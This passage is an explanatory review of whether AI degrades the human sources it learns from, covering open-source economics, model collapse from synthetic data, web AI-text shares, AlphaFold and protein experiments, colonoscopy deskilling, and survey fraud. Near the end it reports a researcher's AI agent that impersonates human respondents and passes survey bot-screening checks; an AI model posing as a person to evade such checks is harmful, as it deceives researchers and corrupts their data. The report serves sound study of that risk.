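β measures how much new software depends on existing software, and θ measures how readily people switch between using a package themselves and using it through AI. Koren and colleagues set β at 1/3 and, in their main example, θ at 3 and v at 70 percent. The reward then falls by 70 percent, but the cost falls by only about 12 percent (0.3^(1/9) is about 0.88). For developers to start as many projects as before, the reward could fall by no more than about 11 percent.

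In the model, the number of packages that developers share is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of releasing and maintaining a package. The reward falls by 70 percent and the cost stays fixed, so the number of shared packages also falls by 70 percent.

That fixed cost is a weak point, because coding agents can also write documentation and fix bugs. If they halved the cost of maintenance, the number of shared packages would fall by 40 percent instead of 70 (0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6). But AI can make maintenance harder. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, says that 20 percent of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated junk, which volunteers had to spend hours checking.

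The prediction also assumes that all of a maintainer's income depends on direct attention. Some maintainers have income from grants or contracts with large companies, which doesn't depend on who reads the instructions. Koren and colleagues calculate that if people who use packages through AI contributed nothing, about 84 percent of income would have to come from such sources to keep the number of new projects from falling. They think many parts of open source fall well short of this.

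Their evidence on income comes from one company, Tailwind, which makes a popular free toolkit for designing web pages and sells paid products alongside it. Its creator says that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023, although the toolkit is more popular than ever, and that revenue has fallen by close to 80 percent. This fits the theory well, but revenue fell twice as much as visits, so something else may also have reduced it. For example, an AI agent that can design a web page from scratch might compete directly with Tailwind's paid products.

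The paper's title is therefore a prediction. Programmers are still adding more code to public projects each year. This is consistent with the model, which predicts a rush of new projects while AI is mainly a tool for professional developers and a fall only after ordinary users switch to it. To test the prediction, researchers would need to track many maintainers' income and count how many quit.

### Have later models become worse?

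The evidence for the first three of the four links differs widely between these cases:

| Source | Does AI still need it? | Has AI drawn people or money away? | Does it produce less as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Probably less than it did | Yes, shown with comparison sites | Yes, though AI's share of the fall since 2023 is uncertain |
| Wikipedia | Yes, AI answers cite it heavily | Yes, readers | Little sign of it up to July 2025 |
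| News sites | Yes, for recent events | Yes for websites in general, less clear for news | Some closures, no count of reporting |
| Open-source software | Yes, coding agents build with it | One company's account | Predicted by a model, not measured |

Stack Overflow comes closest to the full chain, so it is the best place to check for the fourth link, harm to later AI systems. Coding models have not become worse overall. Koren and colleagues cite a test in which models fix real faults in software projects. A version of Anthropic's Claude solved 1.96 percent of the problems in 2024, and a later version solved 74.2 percent by early 2026. The two scores probably come from different versions of the test, but that can't account for such a large gain. Over roughly the same period, Stack Overflow lost most of the new questions it was still receiving.

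This shows that any harm from losing Stack Overflow has been smaller than the gains from everything else, such as better training methods and private records of people's sessions with coding agents. There may still be some harm, because a model can be much better on average yet worse on a particular subject than it would have been without that loss.

The harm should appear first in new subjects, such as a software package released in 2026, on which Stack Overflow has almost nothing. A fair test would compare a model's performance on pairs of packages similar in size and difficulty, one released before the site emptied and one after. The tasks would be of the same kinds for each package, with web search switched off so that the model had to rely on its training. If the model did equally well on both, the official instructions and the code would seem to be enough for it to learn from. None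 of the studies of Stack Overflow described here tests later models in this way, so they do not settle whether the fourth link holds.

There is less reason to expect harm in Wikipedia's case yet, because its editors are still writing. News is the hardest case to check. If a local paper closes and nobody reports on the council, later models will mostly lack information about the council rather than give wrong answers. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this gap, because the people writing the questions also need a published record to get the answers from.

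## What happens when models are trained on the output of other models?

AI-written text on the web can end up in the training data of later models. Such text is a form of *synthetic data*, meaning data that comes from a model instead of from people or instruments. Training each new model only on the previous model's output leads to model collapse. Developers can largely prevent this by keeping the original human data and filtering what they add to it. Even then, they still need people to write about new things, because the original data doesn't cover what has changed since it was collected.

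### A worked example

The simplest case starts with 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. We fit a new bell curve to those numbers, draw 100 new numbers from it, throw the old ones away, and repeat. Each fitted curve after the first is a "model" trained only on the previous model's output.

The standard way to fit the curve, called maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as:

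s² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

- n is the number of samples, here 100.
- xᵢ is one of the samples, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them.
- x̄ is the mean of the samples.

This variance estimate is slightly too low on average, because it measures distances from the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. With n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, or 0.99 times the true variance when n is 100. Each round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original.

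Correcting the bias in the variance estimate doesn't help much. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the estimate right on average, so the expected variance stays at 1. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the variance in each individual run still shrinks to zero, because each round's error multiplies the variance. If the variance were equally likely to rise or fall by half each round, its average would never change, but one rise and one fall would leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A few runs with a very large variance keep the average up while most of the others shrink. With 100 samples a round, the variance in a typical run falls to about 36 percent of its starting value after 100 rounds with the corrected formula, and to about 13 percent with the uncorrected one. The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean is a little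 off and later rounds don't correct the error.

Rare values disappear first. In the original distribution, about 1 number in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value, only about 1 in 1.4 million is that far out, measured in original standard deviations, even if the mean hasn't moved. The share more than one original standard deviation out falls less sharply, from 32 percent to 10 percent.

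The same thing happens with words. Suppose a model is just a list of how often each word occurs, and it writes a new corpus as long as the old one. A word that occurred once has a 37 percent chance of being left out. Its estimated frequency is then zero, and no later model in the chain can bring it back. The formula that Suresh and colleagues derive gives these chances of surviving ten rounds:

| Times the word occurred in the original text | Chance that it survives ten rounds |
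|---|---|
| 1 | about 16% |
| 10 | about 82% |
| 100 | over 99.9% |

The time it takes for a word to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. In a corpus of trillions of words, common ones would therefore last a very long time, but even the largest corpus contains many names and facts that occur only once or twice.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*), tested the idea on a language model. They took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it on the wikitext2 set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic dataset as big as the original. They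 trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued for nine generations. They repeated the whole process five times.

They measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning OPT-125m on the real articles had lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Training later generations on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points, which made them clearly worse, though still better than OPT-125m before fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed a random 10 percent of the original articles into each generation's training data, perplexity rose only slightly.

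The text deteriorated more than these scores suggest. The ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Most of the output drifted towards phrases to which the original model assigned a high probability, as the bell-curve example would predict. But some of it was text that the original model would never have produced, because later models had learned their predecessors' mistakes.

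The setup made collapse more likely than it would be in practice. The main test kept none of the human text from one generation to the next. The models also generated text with beam search, which favours the most probable continuations and so reduces variety from the start.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing real data

Existing data remain available after a model is trained, so in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using synthetic data. In one, each generation's output replaced all the earlier data. In the other, it was added to the earlier data.

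They proved what happens in linear regression, where a model learns to predict an output as a weighted sum of its inputs. Let C be the error of the first model, which learned from real data alone, not counting the random noise that no model could predict. After n generations:

- error when replacing = C × n
- error when adding = C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If new data are added to the old, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original. After ten generations it is 1.55 times the original, compared with 10 times if new data replace the old. After 100 generations the factors are 1.63 and 100.

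The difference comes from each new batch's share of the training data. When each batch replaces the last, it is all of the data, so its noise has its full effect. When data accumulate, the second batch is half of the data, the third is a third, and so on. The new noise in batch i then moves the model only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much squared error.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

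- The true relationship between inputs and outputs never changes.
- The original real data stay in the training set permanently.
- Every generation adds a batch of the same size, with at least two more examples than the model has inputs.
- The inputs are unrelated to each other and equally spread out, and the noise is equally large in every round.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound to other statistical models, but not to every kind. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if the model meets some standard mathematical conditions. It also constructs artificial cases where those conditions fail and collapse can be arbitrarily fast.

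Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried both methods on small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with each generation's output made the models worse, while adding the output to the stories left the models as good as before or slightly better. The larger training set explains only part of this difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly. Collapse was also faster when the models stuck more closely to their most probable words, which suggests that beam search worsened the collapse in the *Nature* experiment.

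The results for images were less reassuring. A model that generated faces slowly got worse even when the researchers kept all the real photographs in the training data. It still produced both men and women, but it seemed to stop including details such as glasses.

### How much harm does a little synthetic data do?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that even if only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set may eventually stop improving the model.

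Their result also comes from linear regression, and a simple average shows how it works. Suppose the real data average 10 and the synthetic data average 12. A model that learns from a mix with 1 percent synthetic data will settle on 10.02. More data of the same mix will only bring it closer to 10.02, never to 10. With a very large training set, the remaining error is about:

extra error ≈ p² × m

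Here p is the synthetic share of the data and m is the squared mismatch between synthetic and real data. In the example, the error is 0.01² × 4 = 0.0004. It never goes away, but it is tiny because so little of the data is synthetic. At a synthetic share of 50 percent, it would be 1, or 2,500 times as large.

This is compatible with the π²/6 bound, which limits how much worse a model can get but doesn't guarantee improvement. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' formula, a model after many generations has far more data than the first model but up to 64 percent more error. Doubling the amount of *real* data would have roughly halved the error.

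Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the mismatch stays the same as the dataset grows and that the training process doesn't distinguish synthetic examples from real ones. Better models would produce a smaller mismatch, and filtering could remove some of the bad examples. In their theory, poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, but this can reverse once a model is big enough to fit its whole training set exactly.

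Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some papers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Others look for the loss of rare cases, a general loss of variety, or a change in how much a model gains from more data. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same chart as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

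Confusion over the word "collapse" persists. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. That is true if collapse means that adding more data stops helping, but a reader could easily think it means the model becomes useless.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic loss of quality as long as developers keep real data and improve their filters. They expect models to lose some rare material but can't say how much. Two of them also worked on the Gerstgrasser study, so this isn't an independent verdict on it. Using a simple model of word frequencies, they calculate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, in which only one word is left. But in the same kind of model, a word that occurred once will probably disappear within a few rounds.

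### Filtering synthetic data

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They may keep only the outputs that pass a *verifier*, a procedure such as a proof checker or test suite that checks outputs without a human judge.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier has to be. Suppose a model gets a share p of its answers wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers will outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means:

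p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Without a filter, φ and ψ are equal, so the model has to be right more than half the time. A verifier that keeps every right answer and half of the wrong ones raises the limit to 1/1.5, so the model can be wrong up to 67 percent of the time. In Feng and colleagues' idealised case, with two possible answers and unlimited data, the next model is perfect below the limit and always wrong above it. In practice, the change is more gradual.

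One experiment used a model that had learned from 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. Its answers were within 1 percent of the correct values on 20 percent of problems. When it generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was that accurate on 60 percent of problems, but the candidate the model chose was that accurate on only 19 percent. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers was less accurate than the original, despite having 50 times as much training data. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy.

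A computer can check eigenvalues exactly, but not news summaries. For summaries, the best filter compared the model's output with summaries written by professionals. Filtering with Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than the model under test, worked about as well as picking at random.

Over many rounds of filtering, the verifier's own errors affect the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that repeated filtering pulls the model towards the verifier's own estimate. A slightly biased verifier can improve the model at first by removing random errors, but the gains then level off or reverse as the model picks up the bias.

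In their test with handwritten digits, they trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping the 10 percent that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the best result was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality fell badly. But the strongest verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so the generator was learning from them indirectly. Weaker verifiers that had seen fewer real images helped less or did harm.

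A filter therefore moves the dependence on real data from the model to the verifier. For example, if a weather centre kept only the synthetic forecasts that best matched ERA5, its next model would tend to learn ERA5's errors as well.

### What old data can't supply

In all these experiments the world stays the same. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse as forgetting the true distribution even when it doesn't change, and the π²/6 proof assumes a fixed relationship between inputs and outputs. Keeping old data solves the problem under those conditions, but software, the climate and the news all change.

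Suppose the true value of something is 10 when data collection stops, and it then rises by 1 a year. After five years the right answer is 15. A model that has kept all its old data and completely avoided collapse will still answer 10, and adding its output to the training set will only add more examples of that outdated answer.

Collecting a new batch of real data every year would help, but a model that weighted all six batches equally would output 12.5. The old data that protect a model against collapse also slow its response to change, unless the developer gives recent data more weight or the model can distinguish data by date. Weather centres address this by fine-tuning on recent analyses, which is possible only because someone still produces them.

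Fresh data also have to be a large enough part of the mix. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that learn in each round from a fixed mix of new real images and their own previous output. It shows that even one of the approximations in running such a model is enough to make it drift away from the real images. A rough calculation shows why the proportions matter. If every round adds an error of 1, and the share of fresh real data is α, then:

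new error = (1 − α) × old error + 1

The error settles at 1/α, where α is the fraction of the data that is fresh, so it is 2 if half the data are fresh and 10 if a tenth are. This is a toy formula, not the paper's, but data assimilation also relies on fresh observations to keep errors from building up.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies already hold large collections of human text, so nobody needs to set any aside for the future. This is a good answer to the fear of collapse, but the stored text won't reflect later changes. Shumailov and colleagues ask for both permanent access to the original data and a continuing supply of new data that language models didn't write.

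### How much of the web is synthetic?

AI generates a much smaller share of online content than the European police agency Europol forecast, though estimates vary with what researchers count. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites the agency's 2022 report, which estimated that the share would reach 90 percent by 2026.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest estimate of how much web content is AI-written in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 2019 to 2026. They ran the text through AI detectors, then corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was AI-written. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*,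 Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used one of the same detectors on English pages from Common Crawl but reported its results without this correction.

Other studies have looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined newly published English websites. The company Graphite studied English articles and lists, and Axios reported the results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

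| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles, since early 2025 | About half |

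AI text makes up a higher share of new material than of the web as a whole because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. The gap between 24 and 10 percent is harder to explain. Language doesn't account for it, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. The correction for detector errors, the choice of pages and the threshold for counting AI-edited text may all contribute.

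The trends also look different. Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles has been level since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues' estimate for all pages has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Both can be true because the AI share of all pages can keep rising as new pages join the old ones, and people can also add AI text to existing sites.

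AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 percent of pages on these sites, which include those of Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favours well-connected and official sites will therefore collect less AI text than one who takes everything.

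But the share of synthetic text in a training set can differ from its share of the web, because some developers add it on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), for example, studies how best to have models rewrite web pages as training material. A rewritten page can still carry facts from its human author, so this differs from having a model generate a page from what it has already learned.

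### Have recent large models suffered?

Language models show no sign of a general collapse. They have kept improving while AI text grew from almost nothing to between a tenth and a quarter of the web. The most alarming predictions have not come true so far, but other improvements could be hiding some harm, as with the loss of Stack Overflow's questions.

The experiments can't settle this either, because their models were small. The largest language model that any of them retrained on synthetic text was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Feng and colleagues only fine-tuned on news summaries. Nobody in these studies trained a large model from scratch on today's web and compared it with one trained on the same amount of human text.

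Human text is also becoming harder to identify. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is safe to train on. Records of where a text came from and how it was made would help, but most web pages don't have them. The easiest way to avoid chatbot text is to use only pages archived before November 2022, but this excludes everything people have written since.

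Any harm will probably appear first as a loss of variety and of rare facts. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that Dolezal and colleagues found the web's range of meaning had already narrowed, and its tone had become more positive, as AI text spread. *SynthSentry* notes that language models in collapse experiments can stay fluent while getting facts wrong, so a test of how well a model writes could miss the problem. A developer could check for lost facts by asking successive models the same questions about obscure people and places, though a newer model's greater size might hide some of the loss.

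## Does AI weaken the science and expertise that supply its ground truth?

AI has not reduced the number of laboratory experiments on protein structures, which supply the ground truth for one of its best-known successes, but it may have changed which proteins scientists study. In medicine, one study suggests that doctors became worse at finding precancerous growths without AI after working with it for a few months. In survey research, AI can already pass as a human respondent, but researchers disagree about how often it does.

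### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out that shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Scientists upload the results to the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive, because journals require it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from the experimental structures in the PDB, the sequences of related proteins, and some of its own most confident predictions. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later the total was more than 200 million. The predictions were free and an experiment cost $100,000, so it would not have been surprising if researchers had run fewer experiments.

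Deposits to the Protein Data Bank didn't fall after AlphaFold2's release. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted the structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found that the rate after the release was the same as before or slightly higher. More than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects. RCSB PDB, the US partner in running the archive, reports a record 20,975 new deposits in 2025. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* also describes an increased federal grant of $49.4 million for the archive.

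One reason is that predictions make experiments easier. In the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the pattern of scattered rays to the shape. Starting from a similar shape, a technique called molecular replacement, makes this much quicker. Before AlphaFold2, the similar shape had to come from a related protein whose structure was already solved. Researchers therefore used the technique about 40 percentage points less often on proteins with no solved relative than on proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points. Among proteins with no solved relative, more than half of the structures with a reported starting shape had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

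Predictions also can't replace every experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need its shape with a particular drug attached. Hill and Stein acknowledge a less flattering explanation for why the experiments continue. Many structural biologists have permanent jobs and years of training in this work, so they might carry on even if the results had become less useful.

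Either way, the second of the four links (AI draws users, money or skilled people away) does not hold here. AI still depends on the source, which is as active as ever.

### Which proteins do scientists study now?

The total could hold steady while the experiments became less useful for training. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, looked for this by comparing about 530,000 proteins according to how well AlphaFold2 had predicted them. For each protein they measured "coverage", the share of its amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed with reasonable confidence. Leaving out some control variables, their main equation has the same form as the one for Stack Overflow, with proteins in place of sites and years in place of weeks:

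log(expected depositsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Afterₜ × Coverageₚ

- αₚ and λₜ again absorb each protein's usual activity and each year's shared changes.
- Afterₜ is 1 from 2022 onwards and 0 before.
- Coverageₚ runs from 0 to 1.
- β is the effect of full coverage compared with none.

No protein served as an untouched comparison, since all of them received some dose of AI, but the doses differed. For all deposits, β is about 0.34, and since e^0.34 is about 1.41, full coverage raised the rate of deposits by about 41 percent. The results for different kinds of structure point in opposite directions:

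| Kind of structure | Effect of full coverage |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | +64% |
| A new shape of a known protein | +41% |
| A protein with a biologically relevant partner molecule attached | +22% |
| The first structure in a group of similar proteins | −49% |
| A fold unlike any already known | −62% |

The 41 percent estimate compares well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, because the term λₜ removes any change that all proteins shared. It doesn't measure growth in the world's total output of structures, so it is consistent with Hill and Stein's nearly flat total. It is also the difference between full coverage and none, which is an extreme comparison because average coverage is 87 percent and very few proteins have none. A typical protein in the top quarter for coverage and one in the bottom quarter differ in coverage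 by 0.39, so their difference in deposits is e^(0.34 × 0.39) − 1, or about 14 percent.

If Mohnen and Gans are right, AlphaFold2 has encouraged scientists to learn more about familiar proteins and less about unfamiliar ones. That would give the next AI system more data, but with larger gaps.

In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using the same archive. They sorted proteins into groups that shared at least 70 percent of their sequence, and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from its group more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the novel share of each project's structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards the fall stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated among papers that cited AlphaFold and proteins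 whose structures it predicted well.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each team compared. Suppose that 24 percent of the structures of well-predicted proteins were novel in 2017, and that the share fell by a percentage point a year to 20 percent in 2021 and then stayed there. Sun and colleagues would report that a long decline had ended. Someone comparing the average for 2017 to 2021 with the average afterward would find a drop from 22 percent to 20, and would attribute it to AlphaFold2 if poorly predicted proteins had seen no such decline. In their own data, Mohnen and Gans found that structures of previously unsolved proteins were already becoming rarer among well-predicted proteins before 2021, so they treat their estimate for that outcome with caution.

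Sun and colleagues' method has its own weakness, because it assumes the old decline would have continued in a straight line. Researchers who already planned to study unusual proteins may also be more likely to cite AlphaFold, since its predictions help most with those proteins. The number of experiments has clearly not fallen, but researchers still dispute whether their range has narrowed.

### The blind test

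Protein science has a regular test on answers that no model could have seen. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has asked laboratories for proteins whose structures they will soon solve or have solved but not published. Teams predict the structures from the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40 out of 100 on the main accuracy score. In 2020 AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90, a score that assessors had long regarded as about as good as an experiment.

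CASP therefore depends on experiments both for the old structures that models learn from and for the new ones that the contest needs. It also depends on a fairly small amount of public money, and in 2025 it was at risk because its grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out. A contest could struggle to raise money once people believe that AI has solved its problem, but a lapsed grant isn't evidence that this was the reason. The 2026 round went ahead, and CASP (2026) still lists a branch of the National Institutes of Health as its sponsor.

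Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind, the company that benefited most, has dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold group, though the public database remains available. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that DeepMind had wanted a problem where success would be clear, and had succeeded. Others are still competing. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories in 2026 with a system that runs several prediction engines and picks the best result.

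The CASP contest is still needed because "solved" applied mainly to single proteins. Its 2024 results suggested that progress had plateaued. The organisers list remaining weak points including antibodies bound to their targets, proteins from viruses and parasites, and proteins with drug-like molecules attached. Many of these have few known relatives for a model to learn from.

The shift in experiments could help or hurt later AI systems. More structures with partner molecules attached should help, and Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, names the expected growth in such data as one of two promising trends. Fewer structures from unexplored groups could hurt, because predictions are a poor substitute there. Developers do use predictions as training data, and *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025)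 notes that AlphaFold3 reportedly trained partly on structures predicted by AlphaFold2. Where AlphaFold2 is wrong, AlphaFold3 would learn the mistake. Nobody has yet tested whether the changing mix of experiments has made a later model better or worse, so the fourth link is unresolved.

### Doctors who work with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas they find, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors in numerous trials found more adenomas when they used these systems.

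Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happens when the same doctors then work without the AI. Four Polish centres began using it routinely in late 2021. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. Budzyń and colleagues analysed only the 1,443 examinations done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

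The share of patients in whom experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from minor to serious.

Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, so a change in who came for examination could lower the detection rate even if the doctors performed just as well. The odds of finding an adenoma were 0.284/0.716 = 0.40 before and 0.224/0.776 = 0.29 after, an odds ratio of about 0.73. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, the ratio was 0.69, so differences in age and sex don't explain the fall.

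The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter, such as the doctors' workload or the reasons patients were referred, could have contributed to the result. The random assignment doesn't solve this, because it applied only after the AI arrived. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may have become less watchful on days when no box appeared on the screen to prompt them, which might wear off quickly, and the study can't distinguish this from a loss of skill. A commentary published with the study, quoted by Scimex, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, but one study of four centres is too little to show how common the problem is.

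The loss matters to patients mainly when the AI is switched off or wrong, but it could matter more to AI developers, because an AI system that finds adenomas learns from images that doctors have labelled. Suppose that 350 of every 1,000 patients have an adenoma. Doctors would miss 66 of them at a detection rate of 28.4 percent and 126, nearly twice as many, at 22.4 percent. If a developer used the doctors' findings as labels, each missed patient would be labelled healthy in the training data, and the next system would learn to ignore growths like theirs.

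The usual safeguard is for a laboratory to examine the tissue a doctor removes under a microscope. This can correct a false alarm, but it can't catch something the doctor overlooked, because no tissue was sent to the laboratory. Developers can reduce the problem by having several specialists review each recording, but this helps less if all of them have come to rely on the same AI.

A doctor who makes labels with the AI switched on will find more growths in total but will tend to miss the ones the AI misses, so the new labels repeat the old system's blind spots.

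Weaker doctors would also make AI look better in trials. If doctors find adenomas in 30 percent of patients with AI and 28.4 percent without it, AI appears to add 1.6 percentage points. If the rate without AI fell to 22.4 percent and the rate with AI stayed the same, AI would appear to add 7.6 points, but 6 of those would come from the doctors' decline.

The Polish study is thus some evidence for the third link, that the source gets worse. A worse source could plausibly lead to worse AI, but developers may use older labels or expert panels, and no one in the study trained a new model on the weaker findings.

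### Surveys and paid raters

AI can also damage a source of data when its output replaces answers from the people who are supposed to supply them. Researchers in politics, psychology and economics collect much of their data from online panels, whose members answer questions for small payments. AI developers use similar pools of paid workers to label data and rate answers.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) summarises his paper on the results, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Survey companies screen out careless people and bots with instructions to follow, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that a machine can answer easily but an ordinary person would be expected to fail. Kiwiblog's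 *AI and online panels* (2025) quotes a 99.8 percent success rate for the agent against these checks.

Checks that AI agents pass can make a survey sample slightly worse. Suppose 900 people and 100 agents take a survey, and all the agents pass the checks but 5 percent of the people fail through carelessness. Removing those people leaves 855 people and 100 agents, so the agents' share rises from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent.

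As with synthetic training data, a larger sample doesn't remove the error. If 60 percent of real people support a policy and 75 percent of AI agents say they do, a sample that is 10 percent agents will show 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 75 = 61.5 percent support. With 1,000 responses, the ordinary margin of error is about 3 points, so the survey's range still includes the true figure of 60 percent. With 10,000 responses, the margin is about 1 point, and the range no longer includes it.

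Westwood showed that agents can do this, but not that they are doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others overstate the danger and conflate separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a newer analysis, which concludes that chatbots have not yet entered survey data on a serious scale. Both teams have ties to Prolific, a company that sells access to survey respondents and would lose business if clients stopped trusting them. Those ties are a reason to want independent checks, though Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey data quality and wasn't involved, called the newer analysis "rigorous".

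Online surveys also had a fraud problem before chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who traced many apparent bots to real people abroad who knew little English and answered surveys for money. He also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker identification numbers for MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. If such people now use chatbots to write their answers, this existing fraud will become harder to spot.

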